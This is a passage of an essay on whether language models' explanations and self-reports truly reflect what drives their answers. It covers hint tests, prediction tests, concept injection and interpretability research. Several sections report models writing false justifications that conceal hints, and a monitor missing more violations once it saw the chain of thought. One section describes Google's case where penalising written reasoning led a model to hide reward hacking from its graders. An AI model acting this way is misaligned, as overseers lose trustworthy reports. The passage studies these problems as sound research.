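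In an early experiment of this kind, in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models followed this pattern when they answered the next question. Their explanations typically gave other reasons for the answer and did not mention the pattern.

Those models are long obsolete, and they lacked the training that leads later "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave hints to two such reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing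 wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

An explanation that omits the hint may still contain the reason that moved the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a hint can shape the reasoning without appearing in it. One of their questions is whether a coin could travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, a model reasoned that the coin would sink and answered no. Suppose a hint for "yes" led it to consider that mercury is denser than most coins, and it answered yes for that reason. The hint test would count this explanation as unfaithful because it omits the hint, even though it gives a reason that moved the model.

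Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests to explanations that had failed the hint test. One such test is to replace the chain of thought with meaningless filler and see whether the answer changes. For some models, more than half of these explanations counted as faithful under such tests. This is a reasonable defence of the models, much like the defence of the shopper who chose the last pair because it looked sheerest. But a reader who does not know about the hint is still missing something important, since a hint for "no" might have led the model to an equally sincere-looking argument for "no".

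Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written reasoning steps had almost no effect on answers to mathematics questions. In another experiment, a model did just as well on a formal reasoning task when researchers replaced its correct chains of reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant ones. The researchers the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings about small open models may not apply to the leading products.

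A convincing chain of thought can also mislead whoever is checking the model. Exame reports a simulated security exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The checking model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only what the other model had done, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not explained the difference or given the number of cases, so the figures are a weak basis for generalising.

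Hint tests are becoming less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases for checking their explanations. A model that ignores hints might still misreport everything else that influences it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore look for influences that nobody planted. They run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real conversations, and use a second model to pick out surprising behaviour. The second model then tests edited versions of the prompt to find out what caused the behaviour. In one case, a program contained a function called randomNum with two inputs named "max" and "min". The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the inputs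 were named "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

Karvonen and colleagues mostly tested models that answer without a chain of thought. When they tested reasoning models, they found many cases in which the chain of thought revealed little about what caused the answer, and some in which it was unfaithful. Unfaithful explanations therefore also occur in response to ordinary prompts.

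Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models are too erratic for tests of this kind. Removing a comma can change an answer, so an answer that changes after an edit may have changed only because the model is unstable. Repeated sampling partly addresses this objection. Karvonen and colleagues took 30 responses to each prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. They also discarded cases in which trivial rewording had a similar effect. A hint test that compares only two answers lacks these safeguards.

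### Using explanations to predict behaviour

If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven sets of data about, for example, heart disease, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each had two possible answers. The test had four steps:

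1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it judges that a patient has heart disease.
2. The researchers find a similar case in the data that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the new question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
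4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers check both predictions.

They score the explanations by what they call **normalized simulatability gain**:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. They had 20 percentage points left to gain and gained 6, so the score is 30%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate overall.

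Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and a score of 36.5% means that explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Even perfect explanations could not have removed all of them, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimate that the highest possible score for Qwen3-32B was 77.8%, and its actual score was 35.6%.

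An explanation might help simply because it is sensible. To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, and compared the scores for the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Model's own explanations | Other models' explanations | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
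| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise the advantage, which appeared in every family, and take it as evidence of privileged access. Most of the models write a chain of thought that the outside explainer did not see, but the Gemma 3 models do not, and they had a small advantage too. However, the other models' explanations achieved about nine tenths of the score, so any capable model that sees the question and the answer can provide most of what makes these explanations useful. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders guessed the same influences that participants reported.

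Some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, at rates ranging from about 6% for the best models to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The men died both times, and the explanation did not mention sex.

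This error was not typical. When the models judged whether someone earned over 50,000 dollars a year, changing the person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education did. Mayne and colleagues infer that models are mostly struggling to put complicated judgements into words, not hiding prejudices. The scores ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. None of these questions gave a model an obvious incentive to misreport its reasons, so the results may not hold for questions that do.

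### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

The comparison between a model's own explanations and other models' follows a design by Felix Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second to predict the first's behaviour from records of what it had done. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. Since the second had seen the same kind of evidence, Binder and colleagues concluded that the first had privileged access to information about itself.

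Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this design tests for privileged access but deny that it shows introspection in a strong sense. The model might simply work out what it would answer in the situation and report that. Similarly, a man who wonders whether he would laugh at a joke can imagine hearing it. He learns something about himself that his friends may not know, but he has not examined how his sense of humour works. Strong introspection would require the model to represent its own states as such, for example to represent that it guessed an answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the results as evidence that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but not that they are aware of how they process information.

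In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether models have privileged access to their own knowledge of grammar. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and these probabilities give a measure of what it has learned about grammar. The researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities. If a model had privileged access, its replies should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched other models', but the researchers found that they did not.

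The two results are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task, and a model can predict its answer by more or less producing it. It has no similar way to find out what probability it assigns to a sentence. A model might therefore have privileged access to some facts about itself and not others. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defends a stricter test, under which a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same or less computation. Singh and colleagues note that some apparent successes fail this test.

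Another experiment, by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, comes closer to the loan case. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, as if a bank had trained a model to give postcodes an arbitrary importance. The models reported their weights accurately. Nobody could have guessed random weights from general knowledge, so the models had learned something specific about themselves. But according to Singh and colleagues, they may have stored it as a fact without monitoring the weights as they used them. Similarly, a loan officer may know from experience that she is strict about debts and say so without noticing what influenced her decision today.

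Without special training, models do much worse at describing themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine kinds of test, including how often they abandoned a correct answer when someone disagreed, lied or broke rules. The researchers then asked the models to predict how often they would do these things in different conditions, and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the models' actual behaviour. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean the predictions were useless.

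When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models' predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. What other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour even better, with a correlation of 0.35. The largest and newest models showed no more specific knowledge of themselves than small ones did. The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they reported less bad behaviour than they predicted for AI agents in general.

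Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI systems behave rather than knowledge of themselves. This is compatible with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because the two studies asked for different things. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the models answered a question and explained the answer in the same response, sometimes giving the explanation first, so the question and its activations were available to them. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour across many conversations, none of which the model could consult. Similarly, a person can say why she has just lost her temper and still be a poor judge of how often she loses it. For an applicant, this suggests that a model's account of her own case is a little more reliable than its general assurances that it never considers postcodes.

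### Training models to report what influenced them

If models do not reliably report what influences their answers, developers might train them to. But this training changes the model, and can change those influences too. For example, a developer might find that a hint changes a model's answer to a question, and train the model to report this. If the training also made the model ignore the hint, the report would be false of the trained model.

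Guo, Ruis and colleagues studied this problem in *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), mainly with the small open model Qwen3-8B. They recorded whether the model's answers changed when they removed a hint. Then they trained it to say whether its answer would change, using those records as the correct replies, with a penalty to keep its other behaviour close to the original. Its behaviour still shifted somewhat, so some of the records became outdated.

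On new questions where the model's current behaviour differed from the original model's, its reports matched the current behaviour 79% of the time. This is surprising, because the training had rewarded only reports that matched the original. The figure was 82% in a second task, where the model judged whether people in Reddit stories had behaved badly and reported whether its verdict depended on who told the story. It was 63% in a third task, about when the model would refuse requests. Without the penalty on changes in behaviour, the reports matched the original behaviour better than the current behaviour.

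The training seems to have taught the model to connect its reports with its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues got the same result using records from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose records matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases. They also trained a model to answer nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers, and its reports about them were right 90.5% of the time. Changes to its activations that altered an answer tended to alter the report too, which is hard to reconcile with Sarkar's claim that explanations have no grounding in what produced the answer. But each model learned to report on only one kind of cue.

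An applicant needs more than a model's answers to direct questions, since she may not know what to ask about. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried to get models to mention influences unprompted. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and noted whether the answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer and for leaving out one that had not. A model could not succeed by mentioning every insertion, because half of them made no difference.

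Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between influence and mention. For inserted words, it rose to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B, both small models. Models trained only to answer yes or no when asked if a word had influenced them did this well but still failed to mention the word in their explanations, so a model can have the information without including it in its explanations. The researchers also report correlations of 0.664 and 0.607 for hints about what someone believes, but they give the same two figures for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a mistake.

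The rewards relied on records from before the training, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's *decisions* shifting to fit these records. Its explanations would then be more accurate because its behaviour had changed to match them. Peters describes something similar in people, who start to follow the reasons they have given. More accurate explanations would still be useful to later applicants, but they would not show that the model had become better at noticing what influences it. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, particularly when they mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of a false mention but tells the reader less.

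Training on planted cues may not prepare a model for ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions. They used the unplanted influences they had found to train the model to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. This improved its predictions for new kinds of prompt and for hint tests. Training models to write full explanations had mixed results.

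### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

Training can also make explanations less faithful. In October 2026, Google described a case of **reward hacking**, in which a model earns a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by rigging the test that its program is supposed to pass. A model often mentions such a shortcut in its chain of thought. Developers can look for these mentions, and might be inclined to penalise them.

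Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty of this kind reached the written reasoning by accident in the run that Google analysed. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

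A model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The penalised run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

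A bank could make the same mistake if it noticed that its model's explanations often cited postcodes and trained the model with a penalty for every mention. The explanations would soon look fairer, but the model might still reject applicants from the bad postcode as often as before, and the bank would have lost the easiest way of finding out why.

### Influences that may not be reasons

A model's success on a hint test or prediction test is evidence of self-monitoring. The evidence is stronger when the model does better than an outsider, because otherwise it may only be guessing well. But success on these tests does not show that the model treated the influence as a reason.

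Cheah and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Secrecy is some evidence of that motive, so the model may have treated it as a reason. Another adverb might change the answer even if it has no bearing on Jordan's motives, and the model would receive the same reward for mentioning either word.

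The professor's hint is similarly ambiguous. A professor's opinion is evidence about the right answer, and a student who changes her answer because of it is treating it as a reason. A model might do the same, or the letter "A" in the prompt might just make "A" a more probable output. In either case, the model could accurately report that the hint changed its answer. A standard hint test doesn't separate the two cases because it only adds or removes the hint. A researcher could instead leave the hint in place and add that the professor was talking about a different question. If the model had treated the opinion as a reason, it should then go back to its original answer.

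Gemma's mistake about randomNum could have been a bad inference rather than a mere reaction to words. A programmer in a hurry might make the same mistake by taking names like "max" and "min" as evidence of what a function does. Renaming the inputs shows that the names mattered, but not how. Keeping the names and adding a comment warning that they are misleading would be more informative, because a hurried programmer who read the comment would check the arithmetic.

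## Measurements inside language models: whether self-reports come from the states they describe

Changing a prompt can show that a postcode influenced a model's answer, but not how it did so. Two models could give the same answers and explanations while working quite differently inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore record and change a model's activations. This lets them measure the model's internal state without relying on what the model writes about it.

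### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no sign of this in its activations. Instead, two paths ran side by side:

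- One estimated the size of the answer. The model combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The other fixed the last digit. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, so a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led directly to a sum ending in 5.

The only number that ends in 5 and lies within five of 92 is 95.

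Since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. They trained a second network to imitate the parts of the model that contain its neurons. It has 30 million "features", few of which are active at once, and these are often easier to interpret.
2. They worked out what each feature responds to. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.
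3. They calculated how strongly each feature affected later features and the answer, dropped the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand.
4. They changed features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they expected.

The last step used the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". This feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If the volumes count up from 1959, volume 36 belongs to 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

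The second network used for the tracing does not reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also don't explain why the model draws on particular earlier tokens at each step. The method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They may therefore have missed a carrying step, although the two paths they found are enough to produce 95. They traced only the answer, so they don't know what led the model to write the sentence about carrying.

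"How did you get that?" is a question about causes, and as a causal report the model's answer is almost certainly false. If the question had been why 36 + 59 is 95, the same steps would have been a correct justification, and a better one than the model's actual method, because an estimate picks out 95 only if it is off by less than five. The difference doesn't matter to a pupil who wants to check the sum, but it matters to someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes, because a person who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas a bad estimate could just as easily lead to 105.

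Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, and separately learned a different way of doing them. If so, it would probably have given the same explanation however it had reached 95.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Even a true report may not come from the state it describes. A model can correctly write that it is a language model just because its developers trained it to write that. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced a stricter test called concept injection, which Jack Lindsey describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researcher changes the state and checks whether the report changes with it:

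1. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records its activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that it is possible to inject "thoughts" into it, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
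4. On some trials, the researcher adds the pattern to the model's activations at that layer while it reads the question and answers.

In symbols, the pattern *v* and the altered activations *h′* are

$$v = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *a* stands for the recorded activations, *h* for the activations during the test and *α* for the strength of the injection.

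Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's released models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The injections also did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. But the researcher had to describe the set-up to the model. When the researcher asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

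The wording of the question matters because injecting a pattern for bread makes the model inclined to write about bread. If asked what it was thinking about, it could answer "bread" without monitoring anything. To report that a thought has been injected before it has written about bread, it needs some further internal signal. Lindsey argues that this signal would have to represent something about the state, such as that it is unusual, but accepts that the evidence for such a representation is indirect.

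Another experiment resembles the one with swapped photographs. The researcher showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. But if the researcher had injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and confabulated a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to consult its earlier activations to decide whether an answer was its own, which is hard to reconcile with Sarkar's claim that models cannot consult such information.

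### What models notice

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%, and they reported none in 80 trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% and Llama in at most 12.9%. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Even the detection is a little suspect, because at one setting where Qwen did well, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported injections more often than that.

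Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they did not edit the activations. Instead, the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Models that had passed the original test often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injected thought, so they may only have detected that something was odd.

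One of those models, Gemma-3-27B, did better in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested whether models that process images confuse injected concepts with things they have seen. In 33.0% of trials with new concepts, Gemma reported an injection and named the concept as a thought, without claiming to have seen it. It raised a false alarm in 0.3% of trials without an injection. This suggests it can sometimes tell an injected concept from a picture, though it failed to tell one from a manipulative prompt.

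Reports of injections do depend on what happens inside the model. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies two internal components, and changing them altered whether the model reported an injection and where in the text it located the injection. But a report can depend on an internal change without requiring much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the open model OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting, compared with 11.1% for guessing. However, a very simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it was right 37.2% of the time on an untrained network with random weights. A large alteration leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself,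 so a model can find it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. A postcode's influence on a refusal may not leave a trace that is as easy to find.

Models may also have information they do not report. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, their middle layers had often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers reversed this. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites a related result, in which suppressing the activation patterns behind refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In Macar, Yang and colleagues' *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection was strongest when models were playing their trained assistant role. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect how willing a model is to report an injection.

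### Reporting preferences that nobody stated

An injected concept is an artificial disturbance, but an applicant wants to know about considerations the model normally uses. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closer to this by extending Plunkett's earlier experiment with random weights. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character has a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, and prefers the option *x* with the higher score:

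$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the weight for attribute *i*, and the fraction puts the attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights are random, so Gregor might hate noise and like high prices. The training data contained only pairs of options and the correct choice for each pair, not the weights.

The researchers then used a standard statistical method to estimate the weights that best fit the model's choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute and averaged its replies. They call the correlation between the estimated weights and the averaged replies "faithfulness".

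In Qwen3-32B, accurate reports appeared much later than good choices. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights behind the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but faithfulness was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.92 and faithfulness was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The information about preferences also seems to have moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce verbal reports could perhaps use it. In a smaller model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made reports much more faithful than training all of them.

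The accurate reports could still have come from a different source than the choices. To test this, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same new character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained settings contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then calculated how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Nobody has to read the reports to run this test, so it would also work for reports in a language the researchers did not understand.

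The two groups' scores overlapped, so the test cannot determine whether an individual model's report is trustworthy. The comparison may also be confounded, because the researchers built all the accurate reporters on the 3,000-step version of Qwen and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step version, and other differences between the versions might affect the scores. When they compared different characters within one version, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197.

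A report and a choice can also come from the same source without any self-monitoring. Atkinson and colleagues' models, like Plunkett's, might have stored a character's preferences as a fact and used it both to choose and to report. They were also answering as Gregor Samsa, so it is not obvious that the reports were about the models themselves.

### Training models to describe their activations

A model trained on the correct values of its internal states can score well without learning to detect those states. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model example sentences about good and bad behaviour, with labels calculated from the model's own activations, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels based on an arbitrary direction in the activations that had nothing to do with ethics. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing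 the more common label. In the first experiment, the model had apparently been predicting labels from the content of the sentences rather than from its activations.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they trained small models to report an internal quantity, such as how active a certain neuron had been at the word "hello". After ordinary training, the reports were accurate for new texts. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value while the model was running, many reports did not change to match, particularly for later layers. The models had learned which texts tend to activate the neuron, so they could report its value correctly without using it. The researchers call this **causal bypass**.

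To fix this, they also replaced the value at random during training and rewarded the model for reporting the new value, so it could no longer succeed by relying only on the text. Reports then followed the changes much better and were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The training carried over to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers it had not covered. For neurons, a small added component read the value off the last layer as a number, instead of the model expressing it in words.

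A bank that trained its model to report how much postcodes mattered would face the same risk. If postcodes mattered most in certain kinds of application, the model could learn to base its reports on the kind of application, and the reports would pass an ordinary check. The reports would become wrong once something inside the model changed, which is when the bank would most need them.

### Reading activations as beliefs and goals

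A loan applicant would learn very little from the activity of one neuron. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed **propositional interpretability**, which would describe AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that an applicant will default or wanting to avoid a loss. Researchers may find that a pattern of activation stands for default, but this doesn't show whether the model believes the applicant will default, doubts it or is only considering it. An account in terms of beliefs and goals would be much closer to what Davidson means by a reason.

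Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the usual method. Researchers look for an internal state and check whether it has the features of a belief: it is usually true, fits with other beliefs, appears across topics and guides what the system does. To find candidates, they often train a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. One early classifier, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". Later classifiers did better, but they might still detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as what experts widely believe.

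Friedman and Duede's main objection draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. A cautious loan officer may assume that an applicant will default, without believing it, because a bad loan would cost a lot. Both states guide decisions and fit with the officer's other assumptions, but belief follows the evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart in a model, a researcher would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, likening the use of internal measurements alone to trying to discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

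They do not reject internal measurements, and the addition case shows why researchers need those too. The model's answer and explanation both looked as if it had carried the 1. Observing its behaviour further might have raised doubts, for example if it had made mistakes that carrying the 1 wouldn't produce, but the tracing revealed the two paths directly.

As Davidson's climber shows, even a complete list of a model's beliefs and goals would not give a reason explanation. Researchers would still need to show, for example, that the model refused a loan because it believed the applicant's debts made a loss more likely. They could combine both kinds of evidence by adding a guarantor to the application and tracing whether the belief about debts still led to a refusal.

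### Representing a state and judging it

These experiments show limited self-monitoring. Some models can report disturbances in their activations, and researchers can train models to report particular internal values so that the reports depend on those values. No experiment has shown that a model can generally report what led to its answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on privileged access "mixed".

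How much self-monitoring this amounts to depends on what counts as representing a state. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the state, but Singh and colleagues deny that it monitors the state as such. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's other processing, and think researchers will have to look inside models to find it. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes a structure that merely runs parallel to a state from a second-order structure that processes it. This standard is demanding. Tang and colleagues explicitly aim for less, and some philosophers think that people know their own minds in less direct ways too.

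A model could meet the higher standard without assessing whether the state it reports is justified. The training by Tang and colleagues rewards a model for reporting whatever value it finds, including random values far outside the neuron's normal range. A model that does this well reports an absurd state as readily as a sensible one. Similarly, an accurate reading of its own activations could show a model that debts influenced its refusal. To judge whether the debts justify the refusal, the model has to consider the debts, the repayments and whether the figure is right.

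A few mechanisms do look like assessments. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for famous names such as Michael Jordan switch them off. Lindsey and colleagues could make the model act as if it knew things it did not by changing these features. They suspect that it partly guesses what it knows from how familiar a name is, which would explain why it once recognised a researcher's name and then invented a paper by that person.

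Detecting an injected concept may also involve a kind of assessment, because the model has to register that something does not fit the context. But an unusual state can be justified, as when an applicant's file contains a strange fact that is relevant to the decision. And if a model had learned to mark down every applicant from a certain postcode, it would detect nothing unusual when it rejected the next one.

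## Tests in conversation: whether a language model answers for what it says

A bank clerk who signs a letter refusing an application has to defend or withdraw it if the applicant brings in a payslip that contradicts the letter. A language model that refused the application will also respond to the payslip, often with an apology and a new decision. Philosophers disagree about whether the model is then answering for its first decision or only producing the words that someone answering for it would use.

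### The dispute over the space of reasons

Before ChatGPT, some philosophers who draw on Brandom asked whether AI systems had entered the space of reasons. When an online shop tells a customer that she will like a book, the recommendation looks like a claim, and she may rely on it when choosing a present for a friend. But she can't ask the shop's software what is good about the book, as she could ask a bookseller, and the software hasn't committed itself to anything. On this view, such systems are sophisticated tools, and the people who use them must answer for the results.

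Chatbots weaken half of this objection because they take follow-up questions. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that they still make no commitments. Sambrotta is defending an earlier article that relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely conforming to one. A child learning to count can make mistakes and accept correction because she is following a rule. Tides only conform to a pattern, so a tide that comes in higher than forecast has not made a mistake. Children learn to talk among people who treat their statements as commitments and hold them to those commitments. On this account, training gives a model only statistical knowledge of which words go together.

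Sambrotta therefore describes a chatbot that offers reasons, meets objections and retracts claims as simulating assertion, and compares this description with three others:

- A chatbot might assert things on somebody's behalf, as a spokesman does. Sambrotta replies that usually nobody identifiable bears responsibility for the content.
- Its claims might be like a small child's, which are partway to full assertions. Sambrotta replies that the child partly grasps what follows from what, whereas the model responds to norms of a different kind.
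- Users might be playing a game of make-believe, in which they treat the output as if someone had asserted it. Sambrotta finds this helpful, because it explains why the output resembles assertion so closely.

Sparrow and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from ethics in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that asserting something is an action, and that only a moral agent can be responsible for its actions. Most people who have considered the matter think that machines cannot be moral agents. If they are right, a machine cannot vouch for what it says.

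Many people consider free will a precondition for moral responsibility. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) points out that human beings are made of individually mindless cells, so an AI system's mechanical make-up cannot by itself rule out free will. List's test is whether we can explain the system's behavior well by treating it as an agent that has goals, chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. List doesn't try to settle whether any current system passes.

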